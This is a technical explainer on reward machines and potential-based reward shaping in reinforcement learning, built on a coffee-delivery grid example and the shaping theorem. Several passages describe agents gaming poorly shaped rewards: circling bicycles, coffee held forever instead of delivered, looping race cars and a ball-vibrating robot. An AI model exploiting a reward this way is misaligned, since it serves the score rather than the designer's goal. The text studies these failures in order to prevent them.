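# Reward shaping with automata in reinforcement learning and its effect on the original objective

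## Reward machines and the objective they are added to

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. A programmer writes the rule that gives out the rewards, and the learning algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Many tasks give rewards only rarely. A delivery robot rewarded only on delivery gets no signal on the way there, and a learner that starts with random moves can need a great many attempts to earn its first reward. One remedy is to reward progress as well. A finite automaton, a small set of states with arrows between them, can track which stages of the task the agent has completed, and the designer can attach a reward to each arrow.

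A reward machine's added rewards change the sum that the agent maximises, so the behaviour that is best for the new sum may not be best for the base objective. The base objective is the expected return that the designer wants the agent to maximise, measured without any added reward.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple

M = ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩.

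Here S is the set of environment states and A is the set of actions. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ is p(s′ | s, a), and the reward for that step is r(s, a, s′). The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. Its discounted return is the expected sum of its rewards, with each further step of delay costing another factor of γ:

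G = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

An optimal policy π* achieves the highest possible return from every state. If q*(s, a) stands for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, an optimal policy picks

π*(s) = the action a with the largest q*(s, a).

Many algorithms, including Q-learning, estimate q* from experience. The discount alone already gives the agent an incentive to earn rewards sooner. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the start, while the same reward on the fourteenth step is worth about 0.25.

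### The coffee task as a machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, explain their method using a small office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. It picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee cell, delivers it by stepping on the office cell, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The task is to deliver coffee to the office without breaking any decorations. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

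A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads events from the environment, changes state on them and outputs rewards. Given a set P of possible events (coffee, office, decoration and so on), it consists of a finite set of states U, a start state u₀, a set F of terminal states, and two functions. The first, δᵤ(u, σ), gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and the events in the set σ have just occurred. The second, δᵣ(u, σ), gives the reward for that transition. The coffee task needs two working states:

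| Machine state | Events on this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine of this kind, with plain numbers as output, a simple reward machine. In their general definition, the machine outputs a reward function, which determines the number from the environment's state and the agent's action. They need the general form for a simulated running robot that receives a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty on every step for the force it applies to its joints. Numbers are enough when the reward depends only on events. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), a paper on connecting language to the behaviour of agents, defines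 reward machines with numbers only.

The machine receives information about the grid only through the labelling function, the code or sensor that detects which events have just occurred. This function maps a step (s, a, s′) to a set of events L(s, a, s′). At each step, the agent in state s takes action a and lands in s′, the labelling function computes L(s, a, s′), and the machine moves from u to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and outputs the reward. The designer chooses the list of events, and an event missing from it cannot affect the reward. The designer often has to write the detectors too, which takes substantial work when the raw state is, say, an array of pixels.

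### Why the policy needs the machine state

Suppose the environment state is just the cell the agent occupies. Early in an episode the agent, without coffee, steps onto the office cell from the cell to its left, and the reward is 0. Later it fetches coffee and makes the same move, and the reward is 1. No function r(s, a, s′) can return both rewards, because s, a and s′ are the same in the two cases. The delivery reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on history.

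The trouble disappears once the state includes the machine's state. The product state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state. The step onto the office cell earns 0 from ⟨s, u₀⟩ and 1 from ⟨s, u₁⟩, which is an ordinary reward function on pairs. The transition probabilities carry over as well:

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The machine adds no randomness. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in this enlarged MDP as in the original problem with the machine attached. Any standard algorithm can therefore be used, and it keeps any convergence guarantee it has.

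The policy must also take the pair as its input. In a corridor with the coffee at the west end and the office at the east end, the right move from the middle is west before the agent has the coffee and east afterwards. A policy that depends only on the cell must behave the same way in both cases. If it always goes west, it never delivers the coffee; if it always goes east, it never gets the coffee; and if it chooses at random, it wanders. In principle, the best policy under a non-Markovian reward maps entire histories to actions, and the number of histories grows without limit. The reward machine for this task compresses each history into one bit, so a table of values over cells only doubles in size.

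A reward machine can distinguish two histories only if some regular expression (a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition) distinguishes them. It can therefore express rewards that depend on sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions, but not rewards that depend on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has ever visited a cell.

### From a formula to an automaton

Because drawing a machine by hand gets tedious for longer tasks, many designers start from linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. LTL adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". A translation program then builds an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences for which the formula is true. Each automaton state roughly represents what remains to be satisfied.

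In *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues give the example of a care robot whose patient must eventually take medication, but not before lunch. The automaton has three states. It stays in q₀ until the patient has lunch or takes medication. Lunch moves it to q₁, and medication after that moves it to q₂, the accepting state, which marks the task as done. If both happen on the same step, it moves directly from q₀ to q₂. If the patient takes medication before lunch, the automaton can no longer reach q₂.

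Attaching a reward to every transition that enters an accepting state turns an automaton into a reward machine. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this construction for several formulas at once. The method runs the automata side by side, uses the tuple of their states as the machine state and adds up the rewards. Automata with m₁, …, mₙ states give a machine with at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. Translating a formula into an automaton can cause much greater growth, since the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, though Camacho and colleagues report that existing tools work well in practice.

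Their formula for the coffee task has three parts: the agent must never step on a decoration; it must eventually get coffee and then eventually reach the office; and, once it has had the coffee, it may be at the office only at the last step. Without the third part, the formula would stay true after the delivery, and under the construction above the machine would give a reward of 1 again on every later step until the agent broke a decoration. That would be a different objective from rewarding the delivery once, yet a plain-English description of the task would probably leave the third part out.

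The formulas here concern finite sequences, whereas full LTL also covers infinite ones. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL in expressive power for that reason. This ranking needs qualification, because a reward machine without terminal states can run forever and reward every lap of a patrol. But the machine determines each reward from the finite history so far, and no finite history settles whether the agent will visit a place infinitely often. For such conditions researchers use automata over infinite sequences, which require a run to visit accepting states infinitely often.

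The ideas behind reward machines are older than the name. In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, considered an agent that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone had asked for it. They wrote such rewards in a past-looking temporal logic and gave an algorithm that extends each state with only the history that matters. They followed it a year later with *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. They also showed that the relevant history can be large, since a reward for something that was true exactly n steps ago can require 2ⁿ versions of a state. In 2017 Camacho and colleagues used automata to shape the reward, adding rewards for progress through the automaton to help planning programs that look only a few steps ahead. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the reward machine in 2018 in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level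 Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, which already contains the office grid and the coffee task. That first version had no terminal states, and breaking a decoration sent the machine to a state from which no further reward was possible.

### Objective, hint or requirement

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the wider literature as using formal languages for "tasks, constraints, and advice". An automaton's reward can serve any of these purposes, and "distortion" means something different for each.

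In the coffee task so far, the machine is the base objective. The environment has no other reward for the machine to distort, but the machine can fail to match the designer's intention. If knocking over a chair is not on the list of events, an agent that knocks over chairs loses nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may forget to penalise a side effect, that an agent may find unintended ways to collect reward, and that reward machines in general do not solve the problem. No score computed from the machine will reveal such a mismatch.

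An automaton can also supply a shaping reward F, which the designer adds to an existing base reward R only to guide learning. The agent then trains on R′ = R + F. The base reward may come from the environment or from a reward machine. In the coffee task, for example, the designer can keep the reward of 1 for delivery as the base objective and add a reward for progress towards it. Shaping distorts the objective if a policy that is optimal for R′ gets less than the best possible return on R. Camacho and colleagues note that an arbitrary F can cause this.

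Even a small added reward can change the optimal policy. If the designer adds 0.2 for every step the agent spends in machine state u₁, reasoning that holding coffee is progress, then with γ = 0.9 and no time limit, an agent that keeps the coffee forever collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + …, which sums to 2. Delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and ends the added rewards. The optimal policy for R′ therefore fetches the coffee and never delivers it, and its return on the base objective is 0. Potential-based shaping provably avoids this problem by making each added reward the discounted change in a number assigned to each state.

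Hints are worth the risk because the unaided problem can be hopeless in practice. The 2017 experiments of Camacho and colleagues include a student-advising problem in which the only reward comes for passing every course in an order that respects the prerequisites. With four years of four courses each, none of five planner configurations earned that reward in any of 30 trials. With automaton-based shaping of the potential-based kind, all five earned it in all 30. (These programs plan with a known model of the environment, so the result speaks for hints in search and only indirectly for hints in learning.)

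An automaton used as an extra requirement expresses something that the designer wants but the base reward leaves out. For example, a base reward might give 1 for delivering coffee and ignore decorations, while a separate automaton penalises breaking one. Suppose the shortest route takes ten steps and crosses a decoration, while the shortest route that avoids decorations takes fourteen. Taking the longer route lowers the discounted base return from about 0.39 to 0.25, but this is not a distortion, since the designer asked for it. An agent's base return should instead be compared with the best base return among policies that keep the rule, which is 0.25 here. An agent that keeps the rule but takes twenty steps gets about 0.14. The requirement accounts for the drop from 0.39 to 0.25, and the further drop to 0.14 is damage. Breaking the rule also counts as damage, whatever the base return.

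A designer who adds a rule should therefore say whether it is advice, which the agent may ignore when following it reduces base reward, or a requirement, which the agent must follow even then. Whether the same automaton and penalty count as a success can depend on which the designer intended.

### Scoring the policy on the base reward

Training curves for R′ cannot show whether a hint has done harm. In the example where the agent is rewarded for holding coffee, the curve climbs towards its maximum while deliveries drop to zero. A fair test measures the learned policy's return on the base reward alone. The machine may still have to run during the test, because a policy trained on product states needs the machine state u as an input. For a requirement, the test must also measure how often the policy breaks the rule.

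Camacho and colleagues did much the same in 2019. In their grid worlds, they paused learning every 100 steps, tested the current policy on every task and divided its reward by the maximum discounted reward possible on that task. A score of 1 therefore meant optimal behaviour, whether or not the learner had received shaping rewards in training.

Toro Icarte and colleagues later switched to average reward per step, again scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1, because the discounted score can fall sharply when a policy is only slightly slower than optimal. If the best policy needs 100 steps and the learned one needs 104, the scaled discounted score is γ⁴, which is 0.66 for γ = 0.9 and 0.41 for γ = 0.8. The scaled average reward per step is 0.96 in both cases. This average is easier to read but penalises small delays less. The agent still maximises the discounted return, and the guarantees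 about optimal policies concern that return.

A low base score can mean that the added reward has moved the optimum, as the coffee reward does, or that the learner has not yet reached an unchanged optimum. In the first case, more training only makes the agent better at the wrong objective. In a small grid, one can tell the two cases apart by computing the optimal policies for R and R′ exactly and comparing them. In larger environments, the usual substitute is to train a second learner on R alone for the same number of steps. This test is imperfect because an agent whose added reward slightly shifts the optimum can still outscore a learner that never finds the reward in R.

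## Bicycle riding and the theorem on safe shaping rewards

The standard warning about shaping rewards comes from an experiment with a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep the bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that the agent learned to balance only from a punishment each time the bicycle fell over. At each step the agent received the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, and it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

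The goal was a kilometre away, and an agent that had only just learned to stay upright would hardly ever reach it by luck. So in their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage from their paper quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

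A simple calculation shows why riding in circles was rewarded. Suppose the agent gets 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres and a distant goal, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and the other half takes it 60 metres back. Each lap therefore earns about 60, although the bicycle ends where it started. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 for progress, but only once. Ignoring discounting, the agent collects more than that after seventeen laps, and it can continue for as long as it stays upright. If it also lost 1 for every metre it moved away, each lap would earn 0.

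Some retellings change where the agent circles. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), it circles the goal at varying distances. The same explanation applies as long as the distance varies, because a bicycle riding in a perfect circle centered on the goal never gets any closer to it and would earn nothing.

Rewards for subgoals fail in the same way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also describes a racing agent that receives reward for hitting intermediate targets and drives in circles, hitting the same targets without completing the lap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score.

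Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the bicycle problem in a 20 by 20 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, with the goal in the bottom right, and gets an added reward of 1 for every move right or down. With γ = 0.99, an agent that alternates between right and left collects discounted bonuses of about 50, while one that goes straight to the goal in some forty moves collects about 33. The reward for reaching the goal would have to be about 25 to make up the difference. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus got worse as training went on, because it was learning to loop instead of heading for the goal.

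### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last one. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, the final move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds 3 for each move forward along the row. A step forward and a step back now give a total of (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1 instead of −2, so the agent gets more reward by going back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal.

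We can fix this by numbering the four positions 0, 3, 6 and 9 and making the added reward the change in that number. A step forward still adds an extra 3, but a step back now subtracts an extra 3. The total for a step forward and a step back is (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without the added reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Take a Markov decision process with base reward R, and let the potential Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state (a bounded function, if there are infinitely many states). Add the shaping reward

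F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Then a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. The theorem has no other conditions on Φ, so a high potential need not mean real progress. Even if the designer gives the highest potential to a dead end, the optimal policies stay the same.

The factor γ in the formula has to be the learner's discount factor. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent loops between a state with potential 0 and a state with potential 3. With the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent gains 3 on the way out and loses 3 one step later, which discounting reduces to 2.7, so each trip gives a net gain of 0.3. With the correct formula, it gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on the way out and loses 3 on the way back, which is again discounted to 2.7, so the net gain is zero.

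### The proof, by adding up one run

Follow a single run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, and the whole sum collapses to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the run never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to 0 as N grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state, so no action can change it. For any given starting state, every policy's return under R + F therefore equals its return under R minus the same constant, so the policy that is best under R is also best under R + F.

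The argument applies to each run separately, so it holds even if the environment is random or the policy depends on the entire history. It also covers nearly optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return on R + F also falls exactly 0.05 short on R, and Klassen points out that the two shortfalls are equal for any policy. His own proof uses the Bellman equation, the recursive equation that the optimal values satisfy, to show that shaping changes the optimal value of each action from q*(s, a) to q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

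### The converse, and bonuses that happen to be harmless

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in general. For any fixed states, actions and γ, and any F that does not come from a potential, there is some transition function and some base reward R for which optimising R + F gives a policy that is suboptimal for R. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the transition function or the base reward must therefore use a potential. Ng and colleagues add the condition "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", and Harutyunyan and colleagues include a similar one in a footnote.

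Without discounting, the bad environment is easy to construct. If all routes from one state to another had the same total bonus, each state's potential could be defined as the total bonus on the way there from a fixed reference state, and F would be potential-based. So if F is not potential-based, there must be two routes between the same pair of states with different totals, say 5 and 3. In an environment where the agent can choose only between these two routes, and the base reward is higher by 1 on the route with the smaller bonus, the shaped reward is higher by 1 on the other route. An agent that maximizes the shaped reward therefore loses 1 on the base objective.

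A bonus that no potential produces can still be harmless in the designer's own environment. The simplest example is F = R, which in general no potential produces. It doubles every reward and so leaves all preferences between policies unchanged. The same F could do a great deal of damage if it were added to a different base reward.

The effect of the bonus of 3 in Klassen's row of positions depends on the discount in the same way. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going straight to the goal about 103, so the optimal policy still goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the direct route about 106, so going straight to the goal is no longer optimal.

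*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one particular task, which include many more than potentials can produce. In a known environment, for instance, a designer can lower by any amount the reward of an action that was already suboptimal. But doing this safely requires knowing which actions are suboptimal, and a designer who knew that would have little need for shaping.

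In some tasks, a repeatable bonus does less harm because collecting it repeatedly also serves the original objective. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a bonus of 0.1 on cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The agent got the bonus for pushing the cart towards the side to which the pole was leaning. To keep collecting it, the agent had to keep the pole up for longer, and it did far less badly than in the grid world. The bonus still changed the optimal behaviour slightly. An agent that holds the pole perfectly upright does the original task as well as possible but earns no bonus, so it would get more shaped reward by letting the pole wobble.

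### Potentials on product states

Nothing in the theorem requires the states to be physical ones. It applies equally to the product states ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment and a reward machine, so the designer may choose any function Φ(s, u) and add

F = γΦ(s′, u′) − Φ(s, u).

The potential may even depend on the machine state alone. The agent then gets an added reward when the machine moves to a state with a higher potential and a deduction when it moves to a lower one. In the coffee task, for example, u₁ could have a higher potential than u₀. While the machine stays in a state with a positive potential, the formula subtracts (1 − γ)Φ(u) on every step. Without this small deduction, which is easy to mistake for a bug, the agent could gain extra reward from loops, as in the calculation with γ = 0.9 above.

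A fixed bonus for a machine transition includes neither the deduction nor the charge at each step. If the machine contains a cycle, the agent can collect the bonus each time it goes around, just as the bicycle-riding agent collected its reward on every lap.

The learner needs u as an input even if the base reward does not depend on history, because the shaping rewards for machine transitions do. The ranking of policies is the same with or without this input, since the argument for it covers every kind of policy. But an algorithm such as Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee when the reward depends on something missing from its state.

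Ng and colleagues had already used such a product state in 1999, without calling it one. One of their test problems, as Klassen describes it, is a grid in which the agent must pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. They enlarged the state so that it records how many flags the agent has. This record is a five-state machine in all but name. Every step costs 1, and the potential is an estimate of the cost that still lies ahead:

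Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5.

Here n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. There are five stages, and the 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is halfway through the current one. If t is 20, the potential starts at −18 with no flags and rises by 4 with each flag, reaching −2 with all four. Calculating it doesn't require the exact distance from each cell to each flag.

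### Episodes that end

In the proof, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishes because the run goes on forever. But most training runs end, so the term remains in the agent's return. The agent's actions determine where and when the run ends, and therefore how large the term is.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first earns a base reward of 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. The designer gives them potentials of 1,000 and 10, and the agent starts from a state with potential 0. With shaping, entering the first state earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the wrong state for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

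In the never-ending version of this problem, the agent would stay in the first terminal state forever and lose (1 − γ) × 1,000 on each step. The discounted losses add up to exactly 1,000 and cancel what it gained on entering. When the program stops the episode instead, the agent avoids these losses and keeps the gain.

The fix is to set the potential of the final state to 0, whatever the formula for Φ would give. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s_{N−1}), which cancels the potential the agent has accumulated. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward itself to 0, but this does not work because the agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the end. Ng and colleagues had treated the shaping rewards in goal states as undefined because the agent takes no actions there. They had not dealt with the potential of those states, which affects the reward for the step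 into them.

Designers who attach potentials to a machine are likely to make this mistake, because it seems natural to give the accepting state the highest potential and a failure state a low one. If both states end the episode, the difference between their potentials becomes an extra reward for success, which can outweigh other parts of the base reward, such as penalties incurred along the way. Even with a single terminal state, the problem remains when γ is below 1. A terminal potential of 50 adds 50γᴺ to the return of an episode that lasts N steps, which creates an unintended bonus for finishing early.

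A time limit can end an episode in any state. Suppose that a task has two stages, that completing the second gives a base reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that the machine state between the stages has a potential of 10. The designer sets the potential to 0 on completion but forgets to do so when the five-step limit ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, an agent that completes the task on the fifth step gets a discounted return of 0.9⁴ × 1, about 0.66. An agent that completes the first stage and then waits until time runs out gets 0.9⁵ × 10, about 5.9. Grześ's rule also covers this case, because it sets the potential to 0 in whatever state an episode ends, even if that state keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

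The programmer should set the potential to 0 at a cut-off exactly when the learner also sets the value of the final state to 0. Grześ assumes that the learner does this, and most episodic programs are written that way. But sometimes the real task has no time limit, and the programmer restarts the simulation every thousand steps only for convenience. The learner should then value the last state using its own estimate of what would have followed. Under shaping, that estimate is already lower by Φ(s_N), so the shaping terms cancel without any change to the potential. Setting the potential to 0 as well would subtract Φ(s_N) twice.

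When γ is 1, Klassen requires that every policy reach the end state with certainty and that the end state's potential be 0. If a policy might never reach the end state, returns can be infinite, and policies then can't be compared by their returns.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the agent learns, for instance when a better estimate of the distance to the goal becomes available. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is possible. In their version, as Harutyunyan and colleagues report it, the potential depends on the time of the visit as well as on the state:

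F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

The sum collapses as before because the number added on arrival in a state is also the number subtracted on departure. A program must therefore use the same value both times. If it updates Φ between the two steps and computes the whole of the next reward from the new version, an agent that gained 2γ for entering a state may lose 5 instead of 2 on leaving it. The difference of 3 stays in the return, and the agent's behaviour can influence it.

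Harutyunyan and colleagues used changing potentials to convert an arbitrary bonus R† into a safe one. While the learner trains on the task, it also trains a second table Φ(s, a) on the rewards −R† and uses it as the potential. In their grid world, the same advice that had trapped the agent before sped up learning when converted this way.

However, the claim that the method preserves the optimal policy looks unsound. A potential that depends on the action lowers the values of different actions in the same state by different amounts, so the learner has to add the potential back before comparing them. Late in training, the learned values have fallen by the current potential, but the paper's rule adds back the initial potential, which is 0 if the table starts at 0. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculate that F equals R† on average once the table has settled. A learner that compares its values without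 correction then maximises R + R† again, the objective that produced the loop.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the added reward adapts during training. It also considers the conditions under which the guarantee still holds when a deep-learning system uses replay buffers or normalises its rewards. A replay buffer stores old steps so that the learner can train on them again. If it stores the sum R + F, the shaping rewards from different periods come from different potentials and no longer cancel. A program can avoid this by storing only the base reward R and recomputing F from the current Φ.

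Normalising rewards by dividing them all by one constant is harmless, but many programs also clip them to a fixed range, which can reward the agent for going in circles. If four steps of progress add 0.5 each and one setback subtracts 2, the cycle adds up to zero. With rewards clipped at −1, the agent gains about 1 on each round. Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how the speed at which the added reward adapts relates to the learner's stability.

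### What a safe potential changes

The theorem concerns optimal policies, but a learner that stops after a million steps has usually not found one, and two learners with the same optimum can stop with very different policies. Shaping is useful only because it can change what happens before the optimum is reached. A bad potential can therefore make the policy reached after a million steps worse than it would have been without shaping. According to the slides from Brown University, a terrible shaping function slows convergence and wastes exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. That limit is little help when the training budget is fixed, because training may end before the agent finds the optimal policy.

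How a potential acts on the learner became clear from a short note. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (the note first appeared in 2003), compared two Q-learners. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and after each step moves one entry by a fraction α of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The first learner starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards from Φ. The second receives none, but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

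When both learners update on the same step from s to s′, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's error. The second learner's entries for s′ are all higher by Φ(s′), so their maximum is also higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to its error. Its entry for s is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s) from the error. The two errors are therefore equal, and both tables change by the same amount. By induction, this holds at every step, so each entry for a state s in the second table always equals the matching entry in the first plus Φ(s).

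For example, let Q₀ = 0 for both learners, with Φ(s) = 2, Φ(s′) = 3, γ = 0.9 and r = 0. The first learner's error is 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, which comes entirely from the shaping reward. The second learner receives no reward, but its starting values give the same error, 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7.

Given the same experience, both learners also choose their next action with the same probabilities, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to the estimate of every action in a state and the usual rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between estimates. These rules include the greedy rule, the rule that picks a random action with a small fixed probability, and the softmax rule, which favours actions with higher estimates.

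For a learner that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping amounts to an initial guess at the values of states. The guess directs early exploration towards states that the designer expects to be good, and experience then overwrites it. Wiewiora concludes that in such cases the designer may as well put the guess in the table at the start and leave the rewards unchanged. This equivalence also gives a second reason for the rule about terminal states, because a program that fixes the value of a terminal state at 0 cannot start with a different guess there.

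If Φ equaled the optimal value of every state, the optimal values in the shaped problem would all be 0, and a table of zeros would already contain the right value for the best action in each state. Klassen therefore advises choosing a Φ that approximates the optimal values. In the plain grid world of Ng and colleagues, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8, the potential is minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half of this potential, a cruder guess that gives the same optimal policies.

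Guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. Wiewiora points out that if the initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions before it first finds a goal. If they are too high, a learner in an environment without randomness needs only polynomial time, because each visit that turns out worse than estimated lowers the estimate and sends the learner to places it has not tried. Grześ cites a similar condition for R-max, an algorithm that assumes the best about unfamiliar states, requiring the potential to be at least the optimal value in every state. The flag potential with its rough estimate t may or may not meet this condition, and the safety theorem holds either way.

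Wiewiora's result applies to learners that store values in a table, and he expected that shaping might still help in continuous environments, where there is no table. In policy-gradient methods, a large class of modern methods, shaping can have little effect. These methods adjust the policy directly and make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. A common estimate of how much better it was adds up the rewards over the next n steps, adds γⁿV(s_{t+n}) for later rewards, and subtracts V(s_t), where V is a learned estimate of the value of a state. Over the n steps, the shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t). Once V has been trained on shaped rewards, it is lower by Φ in every state, so its two terms change the estimate by −γⁿΦ(s_{t+n}) + Φ(s_t), which exactly cancels the shaping rewards.

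Early in training, before V has absorbed the potential, shaping does have an effect, but only through the potentials at the start and end of the n steps. The shaping rewards for stages the agent completes in between cancel out. If the n-step window runs to the end of the episode, only −Φ(s_t) remains, and because it is the same for every action, it does not change the policy on average. A lack of improvement after adding a correct potential to such a learner is therefore little evidence of whether the potential was good.

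## Coffee delivery with a potential computed from the machine

The theorem allows any potential on product states, so a designer still has to choose one. If the task already has a reward machine, a program can compute the potential from the machine alone. Camacho and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and Toro Icarte and colleagues later tested it further under the name automated reward shaping. The machine provides both the base reward, such as the reward of 1 for delivering coffee, and the shaping rewards.

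Solving a simplified version of a task to get a potential is an older idea, and Bahrpeyma cites Marthi's 2007 work as an early example. Camacho and colleagues had also tried potentials based on the number of transitions between an automaton state and the nearest accepting state. Their 2019 method also covers machines that give several rewards of different sizes.

### Solving the machine as a small decision problem

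The method treats the machine as a decision problem separate from the environment. The problem's states are the machine's states, and its actions are sets of events, as if the agent could make any events happen at any time. Each action has a deterministic outcome. The office has eight kinds of event, so there are 2⁸ = 256 actions, though most have the same effect.

Let v(u) be the highest discounted reward available from machine state u in this simplified problem. Value iteration starts with v = 0 everywhere and repeats the update

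v(u) ← the largest value of δᵣ(u, σ) + γv(δᵤ(u, σ)) over all event sets σ

until nothing changes. Terminal states keep the value 0. For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, the first sweep finds no reward one transition away from u₀, so v(u₀) stays at 0, and it finds the delivery reward one transition away from u₁, so v(u₁) becomes 1. In the second sweep v(u₀) becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third sweep changes nothing and the program stops. The method works only for simple reward machines, because it has no environment states or actions to feed into a reward function.

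The potential is Φ(s, u) = −v(u), which gives −0.9 before the coffee, −1.0 after it and 0 at the end. The minus sign is surprising because potentials usually rise towards the goal, and this one falls when the agent picks up the coffee. Camacho and colleagues use the same sign in 2019 and get the same numbers, so it is not a misprint in one paper. The justification in both papers is that the negation encourages the agent to move towards completing the task.

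The added rewards follow from F = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u). "Waiting" in the table means any step that leaves the machine state unchanged, so walking towards the coffee counts as waiting.

| Step | Calculation | Added reward | Base reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting without coffee | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Picking up the coffee | 0.9 × (−1.0) + 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
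| Waiting with coffee | 0.9 × (−1.0) + 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 + 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Delivering the coffee | 0 + 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

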